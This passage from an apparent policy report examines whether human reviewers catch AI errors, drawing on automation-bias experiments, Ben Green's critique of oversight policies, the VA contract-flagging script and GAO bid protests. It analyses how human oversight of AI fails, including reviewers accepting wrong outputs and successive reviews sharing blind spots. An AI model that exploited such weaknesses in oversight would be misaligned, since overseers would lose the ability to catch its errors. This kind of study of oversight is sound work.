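The experiment closest to bid evaluation comes from debt collection. When someone sued for a debt does not respond, a court can rule for the company that sued by default, but it must first check that the paperwork meets the legal requirements. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) tested a tool that helps with this check. For each requirement, the tool recommends "satisfied" or "not satisfied" and cites passages from the case file, which averages about 55 pages.

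The researchers trained 66 law students for 80 minutes, then gave each student 12 real cases and up to ten minutes for each case. They randomly assigned the students to work with the tool or with the files alone. The assisted students faced the tool's own mistakes, not planted ones, and these affected between 2% and 13% of its answers, depending on the requirement. Research assistants produced the answer key, and three of them had independently reviewed every case.

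Assisted students were 5.3 percentage points more accurate and took about a quarter less time per requirement. They caught most of the tool's mistakes but accepted some that unassisted students avoided. They were one to three points more accurate than the tool alone on six of the seven requirements, but the researchers did not show that this advantage was statistically significant.

The seventh requirement, that the company not ask for more than it had originally claimed, shows how the measures can differ. Unassisted students caught 11 of the 18 cases with this defect, and assisted students caught 17. But accuracy rose only from 90% to 91%, because assisted students also rejected more of the sound cases (9%, compared with 7% for unassisted students).

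The students had more time than real court staff, who average about four minutes per case. Worledge and colleagues also checked 92 cases that the Los Angeles court had handled. The court had rejected none of them on these grounds, although six had defects that should have prevented a judgment. People who are short of time miss serious errors even when they don't use AI, so it would be unfair to compare AI-assisted evaluators with an ideal human reviewer.

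### Doctors and persuasive citations

Citations can also mislead. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 dermatology physicians to answer 16 questions each. After answering each question, the physicians saw an AI answer with its sources, judged whether each source supported it, and could then change their own answer. Their first answers were the baseline for comparison. The AI tool again made the errors itself.

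Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. But there were 48 decisions in which the physician had been right and the AI was wrong, and the physician kept the right answer in only 31 of them, or 64.6%. Their perception of the sources made a large difference:

| Physician's view of the AI's wrong answer | Kept their own correct answer |
|---|---|
| No source supported it | 23 of 25 (92%) |
| At least one source supported it | 8 of 23 (35%) |

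When the physicians were wrong and the AI was right, they rejected its answer more than a third of the time, so they were not simply deferring to it.

The numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign the supportive sources at random, so wrong answers with plausible sources may just have come from harder questions. Even so, the result is a warning for procurement, where many proposed safeguards depend on page references. Suppose the tool that drafted the false weakness about overnight staffing had cited page 140, which describes only the day shift. An evaluator who opened only that page would miss the table on page 143 that disproves the weakness, and would think it was justified.

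Citations probably worked better for the law students because a date or a balance in a court file either matches the claim or doesn't. Reviewers have to interpret a medical source, as they do most of a technical proposal.

### Wrong and biased advice given on purpose

When researchers plant errors themselves, they know exactly how many a reviewer could have caught. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes one such experiment, in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale, with suggestions they said came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

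That comparison does not show how the radiologists would have done with no suggestion. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated study of 223 health professionals that did measure accuracy without AI advice. Wrong AI advice lowered their accuracy significantly below that baseline.

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, tested advice that was improper rather than inaccurate. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each professional made twelve choices between two applicants for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier done an arithmetic task or played a game that involved repaying money, and the professionals earned more if the applicant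 they picked had done well.

One group had no AI, another had a "fair" AI that did not use gender or nationality, and a third had a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told participants which kind they had and warned those with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

The warning did not help much. Participants were as likely to follow the generic AI, which was discriminatory, as the fair one. Without AI, their choices favoured women. The fair AI removed that preference, while the generic AI led participants to discriminate against women and Italians. The Joint Research Centre's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) therefore calls for going beyond human checks of AI suggestions.

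Participants did not follow either AI closely. Even when one applicant scored two grades higher than the other, they picked that applicant only about 55% of the time. The discriminatory AI still changed the overall pattern of their choices. An agency therefore can't assume that a tool has little influence just because evaluators often override it.

The participants also had a financial reason to accept the improper advice. The generic AI predicted performance more accurately than the fair one (91.7% against 84.5% in the banking task), and most participants would have earned more by always following whichever AI they had. A bid evaluation tool could create the same temptation by favouring companies that already hold the contract. Those companies might well perform better on average, but evaluators are not allowed to count incumbency unless the solicitation makes it a factor.

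Other experiments have had mixed results on how readily people adopt a tool's bias. In HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*, University of Washington researchers describe a test in which participants picked three of five job candidates after seeing neutral, moderately biased or severely biased AI suggestions. Four of the candidates were equally qualified, and participants' choices tended to follow the bias.

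Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) suggest that some apparent automation bias is ordinary deference to advisers. In three Dutch experiments, one with 1,345 civil servants, people did not defer to an algorithm any more than to a human expert who gave the same advice. In one of the other experiments, people were more likely to follow advice that fitted a stereotype. The civil servants were not, perhaps because a scandal over a discriminatory benefits algorithm had recently made them more alert.

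### Whether the pair beats the AI alone

Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. The losses were mostly in decision-making tasks. When people alone were better than the AI alone, the combination tended to beat both, presumably because those people could tell when the AI was wrong.

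Trials with doctors since then fit this pattern fairly well. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 doctors diagnosed written cases. Those with a language model scored 76% and those without scored 74%, not a significant difference. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. In a 2026 trial cited by *AI Consilium* (2026), doctors with AI beat doctors who used conventional resources but did not clearly beat the AI alone.

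The FAR requires the source selection authority's independent judgment, so an agency can't leave people out of the final choice, even if it concludes from the comparison that it should leave the evaluator out. The comparison is also limited because measuring accuracy requires an answer key. Where competent evaluators can reasonably disagree about a finding, an experiment would measure only agreement with whoever wrote the key.

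### Missing information

*From Process to Evidence* (2026) argues that reviewing an AI-drafted legal document can't reveal omissions "even in principle", and that the only way to find them is to redo the work.

Reviewers who have the source document or know the subject well can notice some omissions. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) collects published results on how often medical reviewers notice missing information. In one study, clinicians who had the source document caught 50.4% of omissions. In another, physicians caught only a quarter to a third of planted omissions, but they did about as badly with planted factual errors.

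Fox and colleagues also tested AI models as reviewers of medical notes. The models distinguished flawed notes from sound ones fairly well when the flaw was an added or altered fact, but did little better than chance when it was an omission. They did better when told to list the facts in the source first and then look for each one in the note.

The same method might help human evaluators, although the experiment did not test it on people. The evaluator would have to draw the list from the proposal. With a list drawn from the solicitation, the evaluator would catch unanswered requirements but miss the monitoring system on page 240, which counts as a strength because the solicitation did not require it. Drawing the list from the proposal requires reading it, so the summary would save much less time.

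### Conditions that change detection

Explanations do not reliably help reviewers catch AI errors. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises research showing that explanations can make people rely on AI too much. They reduce over-reliance when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with doing the task alone. A reviewer can easily check a page number given for a missing certificate, but not a fluent paragraph on why a staffing plan is risky. Visual explanations also failed to protect clinicians from biased recommendations in an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues that *AI Consilium* cites.

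*Trusting the Tool* reports that people rely less on wrong advice if they have to decide before seeing it. This protection is incomplete, since the dermatology physicians had already recorded their own answers and still gave up a correct one in 15 of the 23 cases where a source seemed to support the AI's mistake. Deciding first also means doing the work without the tool, so an agency that wants to save time will be reluctant to require it for every finding.

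**Expertise.** Very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions much better than beginners did, but they still misread more than half of the mammograms shown with wrong suggestions. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a breast-imaging experiment with only about 20 participants, also found that more training strongly protected against automation bias.

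Motivation may matter as much as knowledge. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) compared nine studies that found automation bias with four that did not. Five of the nine used online workers with no stake in the task, while the four that did not find bias all tested experts on work that resembled their own. This is encouraging for evaluation boards if each member reviews findings in their own field, but a network engineer checking an AI-drafted finding about labour rates is closer to a beginner.

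**Time and workload.** More time should help, but the evidence is indirect. The law students had more than twice as long as court staff and rejected far more defective cases. They also had an explicit checklist, and the researchers did not vary the time limit, so it is unclear how much of the difference came from time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that automation bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and accountability, and that a preference for mental shortcuts strongly predicts it. Reviewers are more tempted to take shortcuts when they have 600 findings to check than when they have 12 court files.

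**Feedback.** Participants in the Joint Research Centre study complained that they never learned whether their choices or the AI's had been right, and asked for guidance on when to override it. The study did not test whether feedback would have improved their decisions. Proposal evaluators also get little feedback. The winner's later performance gives some evidence of whether its rating was right, but nobody finds out how the losing offerors would have performed.

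Reviewers can also intervene on the wrong recommendations. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) cites work by Sele and Chugunova in which human monitors were less likely to intervene on the least accurate recommendations. An override log might therefore contain many overrides even though reviewers accepted the worst errors.

### Ben Green's case against oversight policies

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the technology policy scholar Ben Green examined 41 policies that require people to oversee algorithms used by governments. His argument runs as follows:

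1. These policies protect the public only if the people overseeing an algorithm can tell good outputs from bad ones and override the bad ones.
2. Experiments show that people generally can't do this reliably. They accept bad advice and also override good advice.
3. The policies therefore do not provide the protection they promise.
4. They still do harm, because the promise of oversight makes a faulty tool seem acceptable and shifts the blame for its errors to the person reviewing it.
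5. An agency should therefore have to justify using the algorithm at all, show evidence that the planned oversight works, and submit both to public review before it adopts the tool.

Later work supports parts of this. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) examines Avola, a tool that recommends whether people qualify for benefits. The public register of algorithms states that caseworkers have the final say, a claim the paper calls a "comforting but shaky reassurance". *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) adds a reason for the second step: organisations use AI only where it is very good at the task, so the remaining errors are hard for anyone to spot.

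The best reply is that the second step is too general, because whether oversight works depends on the task, the reviewer and the tool. The law students caught most of the AI's mistakes. De-Arteaga and colleagues (2020) studied child welfare staff who decided which reports of possible neglect to investigate. When a technical fault produced wrong risk scores, the staff were less likely to follow them than correct ones, even though some overrides needed a supervisor's approval. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges and algorithms, cites a 2025 finding that some judges do better than the algorithm that advises them.

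Green can accept all of this. If oversight works in some settings but not others, an agency can't know whether its own oversight works until it checks, and checking is his fifth step. The reply refutes a blanket claim that people can't oversee AI, but it doesn't refute his main recommendation.

Another reply is that, besides catching errors, review provides an official who can state the reasons for the award and defend them in a protest. This is a benefit if the official understands the finding. Otherwise, Green's fourth step applies, and the official mainly serves to take the blame for the agency.

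### The script that flagged Veterans Affairs contracts

In 2025, the Department of Veterans Affairs used AI to help cancel existing contracts, not to choose winners for new ones. Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer with the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, wrote a script that sorted contracts into those the department should keep and those it could cancel, which he called "munchable". ProPublica obtained the code and the list of flagged contracts and reported on them in June 2025.

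Lavingia finished the first version of the script on his second day on the job. The script gave a general-purpose language model only the first 10,000 characters of each document, or about 2,500 words. The model had to use that excerpt to extract basic facts, such as the contract's value, and then decide whether the work directly supported patient care and whether VA staff could do it themselves. The instructions did not explain how VA operates or which contracts the law requires.

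The results included several kinds of error, which ProPublica traced to the instructions and the missing text:

- The model put the value of about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, though some were worth as little as $35,000.
- It flagged internet service for VA offices because it was several steps removed from patient care.
- It flagged the maintenance of ceiling lifts, which staff use to move patients safely. It had marked every field for that contract "not found", and then assumed that the contract was for administrative support.

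The list included more than 2,000 contracts. Lavingia said that he passed it to VA employees, that nobody cancelled a contract without human review, and that staff later corrected the wrong values. VA told ProPublica that career specialists, contracting officials and senior leaders had all reviewed the decisions. The value of these successive reviews depends on how independent they are of one another.

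A detection rate cannot be calculated from this. VA reported cancelling nearly 600 contracts, and Democratic Senate staff counted 655. Even if all of them came from the list, the department had acted on at most about a third of the flags. Staff may have rejected the other flags as mistakes, kept the contracts for other reasons, or not reviewed them yet. ProPublica found at least two dozen flagged contracts among the cancellations, including one to maintain a gene sequencing device used in cancer research, but the department did not publish its reasons.

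The one correction Lavingia described is the easiest kind to make, because anyone can look up a contract's value in a public database. To decide whether a hospital can manage without a service, a reviewer has to know how the hospital works, and some VA staff had very little opportunity to explain that. In contract reviews earlier in 2025, before the script existed, one employee had only a few hours to justify a contract, and an internal email limited the justification to 255 characters. It is unclear whether the same limits applied to the AI-generated list.

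Feedback to the tool was also one-sided. ProPublica found that the only changes made to the instructions in response to past errors addressed cases where the model had flagged too few contracts. Reviewers were left to catch the cases where it flagged too many.

The case counts against the idea that organisations only deploy AI that is already good at its task. The errors were frequent and some were obvious, which should have made them easier to find. But for a reviewer facing 2,000 flags of such poor quality, working through the list is hardly better than starting again.

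### Applying the results to source selection

Each experiment most closely resembles one part of bid evaluation. The last column is a judgment about how well reviewers in a real competition would catch errors compared with those in the experiment.

| Task in bid evaluation | Closest evidence | Important difference | Likely effect on detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking compliance | Worledge and colleagues | Requirements change with every solicitation, so evaluators can't learn one fixed list | Lower |
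| Relying on a summary | The omission studies in Fox and colleagues | Proposals are much longer than medical notes | Lower |
| Confirming a cited weakness | Chanda and colleagues | Board members can discuss a finding before they record it | Somewhat higher |
| Accepting a draft rating | Dratsch and colleagues | A tool that was wrong in 12 of 40 cases might soon lose the board's trust, while a better tool would keep it | Unclear |
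| Choosing between two offerors | Gaudeul and colleagues | The official has to write down reasons and may face a protest | Somewhat higher |

The experiments were also short. The law students used the tool for one session, and Worledge and colleagues warn that reviewers might rely on it too much or too little after weeks or months of use. They plan a year-long study with the Los Angeles court. An evaluator who has seen a tool produce good findings in six competitions may approach the seventh very differently from someone who first used the tool that morning.

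Planners without local measurements have to guess how well reviewers catch errors. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates AI checks on payments in the federal food assistance programme and assumes that human reviewers correct 80% of the real errors the AI flags. If that rate is 60%, 17 jurisdictions reach their error-reduction target through AI-only review, and if it is 100%, 21 do. Those reviewers have a flag pointing to each error, but an evaluator reading an AI-drafted weakness has to notice without one that the tool is wrong, so 80% would be an optimistic assumption for procurement.

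## Whether successive reviews and bid protests catch what remains

An agency can add reviewers if it does not trust one to catch AI errors. A source selection already has several: an evaluator accepts or rejects each finding, the chair of the evaluation board approves the board's report, and the source selection authority compares the offerors. A losing offeror can then protest. The number of errors that remain depends partly on how many reviewers there are, but much more on what each of them reads.

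### The arithmetic of several tiers

Suppose an AI tool makes 100 errors and each reviewer misses 40% of the errors that reach them. The evaluator misses 40, the board chair misses 16 of those, and the source selection authority misses about six of the 16. The combined miss rate is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.064, or 6.4%.

Multiplying is valid only if the reviewers' mistakes are independent, meaning that an error the evaluator missed is no harder for the chair to catch than any other error. That is unlikely if the chair and the source selection authority read only the evaluator's summary. If the evaluator overlooks a table on page 143 that describes overnight staffing and reports that the proposal doesn't cover it, they can't learn about the table from the summary. They might notice that two findings contradict each other, but they can't tell when a finding contradicts the proposal. Nearly 40 of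 the 100 errors can then survive in a file that shows three approvals.

Most real cases probably fall in between, because some errors are hard for everyone to see. Suppose there is some share of errors that no reviewer can detect, perhaps because the tool cites a page that seems to support them, and reviewers catch enough of the other errors to keep each person's overall miss rate at 40%.

| Errors nobody can detect | Errors that survive two reviewers | Errors that survive three reviewers |
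|---|---|---|
| 0% | 16% | 6.4% |
| 10% | 20% | 13.3% |
| 20% | 25% | 21.3% |
| 30% | 31.4% | 30.2% |
| 40% | 40% | 40% |

If each reviewer misses a share *m* of the errors, and a share *u* is undetectable to all of them, then the share that survives *n* reviewers is *u* + (1 − *u*) × ((*m* − *u*) / (1 − *u*))ⁿ. In the 30% row, the third reviewer catches about one more error in every hundred.

Every reviewer in the table detects 60% of errors, so an agency that tested its reviewers one at a time could not tell which row applied to it. It would have to give two reviewers the same set of known errors, have them work separately, and count the errors both missed. If both missed 16 in a hundred, their mistakes would look independent, but if both missed 31, they would share a blind spot, and a third reviewer with the same training and documents would add very little.

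People may also take less care when they know someone else will check. If two reviewers each relax until they miss 65% of errors, 42% will get past both, slightly more than would get past one careful reviewer.

Extra tiers can also introduce errors, because reviewers sometimes change correct findings. Suppose 60 of 600 findings are wrong, and each reviewer fixes 60% of the wrong findings they see but makes 5% of the correct ones wrong. The first reviewer reduces the number of wrong findings to 51, the second to about 48, and the third to about 47. Each reviewer introduces around 27 new errors, which cancel out most of the corrections.

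### What makes a later review independent

A later reviewer adds the most by consulting material the earlier one did not. For example, the source selection authority could check a sample of findings against the proposals, including some that the evaluator accepted without changes. This would add much more than reading the same summary more slowly.

Reviewers can also ask different questions. A lawyer who knows nothing about network security can still notice that a weakness is unrelated to the solicitation's criteria. An official comparing two offerors may notice that having two night analysts counted against one but not the other. Both checks can work even if the evaluator misread page 143, but neither would reliably catch a false statement about that page.

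A second AI tool is not necessarily independent either. The Veterans Affairs script described earlier gave its model only the first 10,000 characters of each document. Even a better model would lack the same information if it were given the same excerpt.

The FAR does little to make the tiers of review independent. The source selection authority must use independent judgment in choosing between offerors, but may take the underlying findings from the board. An official can therefore comply with the rule while adding almost nothing to the agency's chance of catching a factual error.

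### The mistaken weakness in the TRAX award

White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico is the Defense Department's largest open-air land test range. In May 2025 the Army asked for proposals to provide engineering support for testing there. It received three, including one from TRAX International and one from Southwest Range Services, which already held the contract. GAO's *TRAX International Corporation* (2026) sets out how the Army evaluated those two:

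| | TRAX | Southwest Range |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluated price | $419,992,258 | $449,372,096 |
| Mission capability (overall) | Outstanding | Outstanding |
| Management and staffing | Outstanding: one significant strength, two strengths | Outstanding: two significant strengths, four strengths |
| Continuity of operations | Good: two strengths, one weakness | Outstanding: three significant strengths |
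| Past performance | Substantial confidence | Substantial confidence |
| Small business participation | Outstanding | Outstanding |

Mission capability was the most important factor, and within it management and staffing counted for significantly more than continuity of operations. The non-price factors together counted for significantly more than price. The source selection authority saw no meaningful difference in past performance or small business participation. He decided Southwest Range's technical advantages were worth an extra $29,379,838, about 6.5% of its price.

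The Army assigned TRAX's proposal one weakness. It recorded that TRAX planned to realign the existing workforce by mirroring the range's organisational structure. TRAX protested that its proposal mentioned "mirroring" only once, in a different section, and that the relevant section described no such plan. The Army conceded that it had "errantly assigned" the weakness.

By then the source selection authority had repeated the error in the award decision document, along with the other findings. Because TRAX knew what its own proposal said, it caught the error that both the board and the official had missed.

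GAO nevertheless denied the protest on 14 May 2026. The official had listed the weakness, but he did not discuss it when explaining why Southwest Range was better, and relied instead on that company's strengths. The weakness also fell under the less important part of mission capability. GAO concluded that the mistake had not deprived TRAX of a substantial chance of winning.

The result is plausible. Without the weakness, TRAX would still have had two ordinary strengths on continuity of operations against three significant ones, and fewer strengths on management and staffing. But GAO inferred what had influenced the official from his written reasons, which may not have included everything that did. GAO also did not discuss whether TRAX would have been rated "outstanding" on continuity without the weakness. The inference would be weaker if an AI tool had drafted the official's reasons, because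 an omission from the draft would reveal less about what influenced him.

GAO checked other findings closely. TRAX argued that Southwest Range did not deserve credit for promising to keep all of the current staff, because its proposal gave a retention rate of 97%. GAO read the surrounding pages, found a chart showing 3% attrition on the first day of the earlier contract in December 2019, and concluded that the 97% described that contract. It also compared the two organisation charts, which supported the Army's view that Southwest Range had fewer layers. Several of TRAX's departments reported to the programme manager through a deputy, while Southwest Range's reported to the manager directly.

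A protest can therefore be a much more independent check than another approval inside the agency, because GAO goes back to the proposals, guided by a company with a strong incentive to look for mistakes.

### Whether AI invented the weakness

GAO's decision does not mention AI. The claim that AI invented the weakness comes from a lawsuit that TRAX filed at the Court of Federal Claims in late July 2026. Federal News Network's *Lawsuit over Army's use of AI in contract award could increase transparency* quotes the complaint's allegation that the weakness "appears to be a classic AI hallucination" that nobody on the evaluation board checked. TRAX wants the court to order a new evaluation and award decision. Defense One's *Did AI blow a $450M Army contract decision?* reports that the Army declined to comment on the case. No ruling had been reported by early December 2026.

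There is little evidence so far that AI caused the mistake. Language models can attribute plans to documents that don't contain them, but an evaluator reading several long proposals could also easily remember the word "mirroring" from one section and record it under another. TRAX says the Army has not explained how the mistake happened, and the Army has reportedly not said whether the board used AI.

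TRAX has a stronger argument, which the court could accept even if a person wrote every word of the evaluation. TRAX argues in its complaint that because the Army paid a $29.4 million premium, there is a "reasonable possibility" that removing the weakness would have changed the outcome. This directly challenges GAO's finding on prejudice.

The complaint also alleges that the source selection authority "simply adopted" the board's findings. Officials are allowed to do that, but if he did, the board and the official together provided only one check for factual errors.

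Ira Rushing of Tully Rinckey told Federal News Network that agencies now have to prove that a person "meaningfully reviewed" whatever AI produced. This is more a prediction than settled law, because the protester still has to show that the award was arbitrary. Rushing expects that if the case survives a motion to dismiss, the most interesting information will come from discovery, in which the court can order the government to hand over evidence. Discovery could be difficult to get, because the court normally decides bid protests on the agency's own record, and TRAX would have to persuade it that the record is incomplete.

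### Which errors a protest can reach

A protest can correct an error only if someone challenges the award. Winners do not complain about strengths they did not earn, and a company that expects to lose anyway has little reason to pay lawyers. A protester also needs evidence. Greenberg Traurig cites an August 2025 decision in which GAO required "credible allegations that are supported by evidence", and notes that this standard can be hard to meet for a company that has received only a debriefing, or none.

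The company or its lawyers must also be able to find the error in the material they can see. National Law Review lists signs that evaluators may have used generative AI, some much more useful than others. A finding that misstates the proposal is good evidence of an error, whoever wrote it, because the company can point to the page. Stock phrases such as "lacks sufficient detail" prove very little, since people write that way too. Prompt-like text left in an evaluator's notes would be good evidence of AI use but would not show that the finding was wrong.

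Protesters can more easily prove that an agency failed to document its reasons than that it used an undisclosed AI tool. In a decision released in February 2026, GAO told the Defense Intelligence Agency to re-evaluate proposals for an $815 million order and adequately document its new decision, according to Bloomberg Government's *Amentum, SOS Win Protest of General Dynamics Intelligence Award* (2026). That case apparently did not involve AI. PubKGroup's *The Government Is Evaluating Bids with LLMs* predicts that the first successful protest over AI evaluation will probably succeed because of a similar failure to document the agency's reasons. It adds that the "reasoning" text some models produce does not necessarily relate to their final output, so an agency probably could not use that text as its documented judgment.

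The prediction is reasonable for agencies that copy a tool's conclusions and keep nothing else. But an agency that relies too much on AI could also end up with an unusually full file, which Tillipman calls the documentation paradox. A protester would then have to show that the agency's reasons were wrong, which is harder than showing that they were missing.

Finally, GAO requires that the error caused competitive prejudice, meaning that the protester would have had a substantial chance of winning without it. In the cybersecurity competition, suppose the source selection authority writes that the $21 million proposal is not worth the extra $2.5 million because its overnight staffing is weak. If page 143 shows that the proposal does not have this weakness, the offeror has a good case. Now suppose the official lists the same weakness in a table but explains the choice entirely by the cheaper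 offeror's faster response to incidents. The protester would probably lose, as TRAX did, even though the tool made the same mistake.

The prejudice rule is a sensible test for whether to reopen an award, but it is poor quality control for an AI tool. Few people would want the Army to repeat a competition worth over $400 million because of a finding that did not affect the outcome. But a harmless error in one competition may come from a fault that determines the outcome of the next, and a denied protest does not require the agency to check for such a fault.

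### How the AI allegation in Salient CRGT failed

Salient CRGT competed for an order to provide cloud services for the government's background investigation system. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency chose Omni Fed in June 2025, and Salient protested. The agency offered to re-evaluate both companies, so GAO dismissed the protest. The agency picked Omni again, and Salient filed a second protest.

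In the second evaluation, both companies received a "high confidence" rating for experience. Omni also received "high confidence" for its technical approach and its response to a case study, while Salient received "low confidence" for both. Omni's price was $472,230,815 and Salient's was $550,151,834.

In GAO's *Salient CRGT, Inc* (2026), Salient alleged that the agency had improperly relied on AI instead of its own evaluators. It used the allegation to support its other complaints rather than as a separate ground of protest. The agency attested in response that "human evaluators" had assessed the quotations. Salient did not answer, so GAO treated the allegation as abandoned and dismissed it in a footnote to its 5 January 2026 decision.

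GAO therefore did not decide whether the agency had used AI or whether doing so would have been improper. The agency's statement, at least as GAO summarises it, does not rule out AI use, because a person who accepts an AI-drafted weakness is still a human evaluator. To rebut the statement, Salient would have needed evidence of what the evaluators did before they recorded their findings, and the agency would have held that evidence.

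Proving the allegation might not have helped Salient, because the award would probably have stood even if a tool had invented every weakness in its evaluation. GAO reasoned that if Salient had deserved the highest rating on both contested factors instead of the lowest, it would have been technically equal to Omni. Salient would still have cost about $78 million more, and the source selection authority had already declined to pay more for another company whose ratings matched Omni's.

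That reasoning depends on Omni's own ratings being sound, and GAO checked at least one of them against outside evidence. Salient argued that Omni had never done comparable work, but an Air Force official had certified that an earlier Omni contract supported 600 software developers a day, more than the 200 to 500 expected on the new order. A customer's certificate is useful for catching AI errors because it doesn't come from the AI tool or the evaluation board.

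The type of purchase also matters, because a protester can check less when the agency has to document less. In Salient, the agency bought through a government-wide supply schedule, for which the FAR requires less documentation, and GAO took this into account when it upheld the agency's view of Omni's staffing.

### Why the sustain rate is not an error rate

GAO (2025) received 1,688 cases in fiscal 2025, of which 1,617 were protests and the rest were claims for costs and requests for reconsideration. It decided 380 on the merits and sustained 53 of those, or 14%. This rate doesn't measure the share of awards that agencies got wrong.

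Suppose agencies make 1,000 awards and losing offerors protest 100 of them. Forty of the protested awards contain a false finding, and the agencies voluntarily reopen 20 of those, which leaves 80 protests for GAO to decide. GAO sustains 11, because in the other nine flawed awards the protester cannot prove the error or show prejudice. The sustain rate is 14% no matter how many of the 900 unprotested awards contain a false finding. The error rate across all 1,000 awards would be 5% if ten of the unprotested awards did and 30% if 260 did.

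GAO denied the TRAX protest, for example, even though the Army admitted a mistake. A single dispute can also have several docket numbers (TRAX had three), so the number of cases can exceed the number of awards.

The sustain rate also varies too much from year to year to measure evaluators' accuracy. It fell from 31% in fiscal 2023 to 16% in 2024 and 14% in 2025. Evaluators' care did not improve enough in one year to halve the rate, which also depends on the mix of cases that reach a decision. That mix can change for many other reasons.

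GAO's "effectiveness rate", the share of protesters who obtain some relief through either a sustained protest or corrective action by the agency, was much higher, at 52%. It better reflects how often protests get a result, but it is not an error rate either, because an agency may reopen an award after finding a serious mistake or because re-evaluating is cheaper than litigating. Salient's first protest led to a new evaluation and the same winner.

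Corrective action also hides information about AI. GAO notes that agencies are not required to report why they take corrective action, and do not do so. If an agency found that a tool had invented several weaknesses, it could reopen the competition without telling anyone else about the tool. Few AI errors would then appear in published decisions, even if such errors were common.

GAO reports that protests in fiscal 2025 succeeded most often because of unreasonable technical evaluations, unreasonable cost or price evaluations, and unreasonable rejections of proposals. An AI-drafted weakness in a proposal's evaluation would fall under technical evaluation, and a false compliance flag that eliminated an offeror would fall under rejection. Protests can therefore address both kinds of error, but GAO's figures do not show how often AI caused one.

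### When a proven error leaves the contract in place

GAO can only recommend a remedy. Agencies nearly always follow its recommendations, and only one declined to follow them fully in fiscal 2025. The Air Force had required companies' satellite terminals to be certified when they submitted proposals, then chose one that was not. GAO sustained the protest and recommended that the Air Force either re-evaluate the proposals or change the requirement and ask for new ones. The Air Force refused, citing cost, delay and national security. The winner had continued working in the meantime, which GAO said had made the costs and delays worse.

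The Court of Federal Claims can order an agency to stop, but it does not always do so when it finds an error. In March 2026 it found that the Navy had wrongly credited Solute with its parent company's past performance. *Solute's $103 Million Navy Award Stands Despite Evaluation Flaw* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reported that the contract went ahead because the protester, Noblis, had not specifically asked for an injunction. The following month, *DHS Error Can't Stop Law Enforcement Training Contracts* (Lyskawa, 2026) described a ruling that the Department of Homeland Security had misevaluated the winner's proposals for two contracts, though the judge declined to halt either one.

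An agency that relies on bid protests to correct its AI tools' errors therefore risks leaving the wrong company with the work, even when a protest identifies the error.

### The proposed disclosure rule in FAR Part 33

The FAR Council has proposed a change that could help more companies see errors. A company can already protest to the agency instead of GAO or the court, and can ask for an independent review by someone above the contracting officer. According to Inside Government Contracts, a blog by the law firm Covington, that official either decides the protest directly or hears an appeal from the contracting officer's decision, depending on the agency.

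Under the proposal of 23 June 2026, a company that chose independent review would receive a redacted copy of the source selection decision within a reasonable time, unless it already had one. It could then send the reviewer a supplemental statement based on what it learned there. Comments closed on 23 July and the rule is not yet final, but agencies have adopted similar text through their deviations. The Treasury Department's *TREASURY RFO Deviation Part 33* includes the same two rights, so some companies can use them now.

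Law firms describe the disclosure differently. Hogan Lovells' *FAR Council releases multiple RFO proposed rules* says protesters could receive the agency's final technical evaluation as well as its decision. The text Greenberg Traurig quotes mentions only the decision. The difference matters because the evaluation is more likely to contain the detail behind each finding. A decision might list only a staffing weakness, while the evaluation might cite the page the evaluator misread.

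Even the decision alone would help a company spot false weaknesses, if the official described them. It could help more with missed strengths, because the company can see that its monitoring system is not on the list of its recorded strengths. The redactions would make unequal treatment harder to spot, because they would probably remove much of the detail about the winner.

The change would matter least for the largest defence contracts. The Defense Department must already include the redacted decision in any required debriefing on an award above $150 million. For awards between $15 million and $150 million, small businesses and nontraditional defence contractors can ask for it. The new right would help a company more if it lost a $20 million competition at a civilian agency, or competed for a contract that came with no debriefing.

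The quoted text does not require an agency to disclose whether it used AI, which findings a tool drafted, or what the evaluator changed. A company could learn that a finding was false without learning where it came from. That may be enough to win back a contract, but it would not help the agency decide whether to stop using the tool. Another new duty could help, because contracting officers would have to report each protest to the head of the contracting activity as soon as practicable. An official who saw several complaints about invented weaknesses might suspect a common cause.

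The Council's aims conflict. It wants more companies to use agency-level protests and is offering them more information as an incentive. But according to the Treasury Department's summary, the new purpose statement emphasises that protests are not a way for offerors to gain additional insight. For AI errors, that insight is most of a protest's benefit, because a company can't challenge a finding it has never seen.

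Companies may also doubt the reviewer's independence. SmallGovCon's *FAR 2.0 Update* reports that contractors hesitate to use agency protests because the same procurement staff would be reconsidering their own decision. Under the current rule, the reviewer may be inside or outside the contracting officer's supervisory chain. If a reviewer inside it reads only the decision and the board's report, the agency has added another review based on the same summary. The company can change this by using its supplemental statement to tell the reviewer which page of the proposal to open.

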